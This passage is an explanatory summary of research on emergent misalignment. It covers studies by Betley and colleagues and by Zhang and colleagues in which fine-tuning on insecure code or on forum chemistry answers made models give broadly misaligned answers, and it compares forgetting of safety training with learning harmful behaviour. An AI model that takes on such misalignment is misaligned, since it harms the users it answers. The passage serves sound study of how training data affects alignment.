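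Forgetting alone cannot explain why models trained on insecure code become misaligned. Models trained in a very similar way on secure code did not, so the amount of training was not the cause. Misalignment also appeared in a base model, which had no alignment training to forget. The tuned base models answered everything with code, so Betley and colleagues embedded their test questions in a program. In that setting, the model trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, unlike the one trained on secure code.

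Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment, but so did training on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Training on good chemistry answers presumably doesn't make a model malicious, so some of what a judge model scores as misalignment may be the loss of earlier safety training.

A smaller learning rate or a shorter run can limit how much a model forgets while it learns something useful. When the training data teaches harmful behaviour, these settings help mainly because the model learns less of that behaviour. Changing the data worked better. In another comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for insecure code, for example for teaching purposes, and the broad misalignment did not appear.
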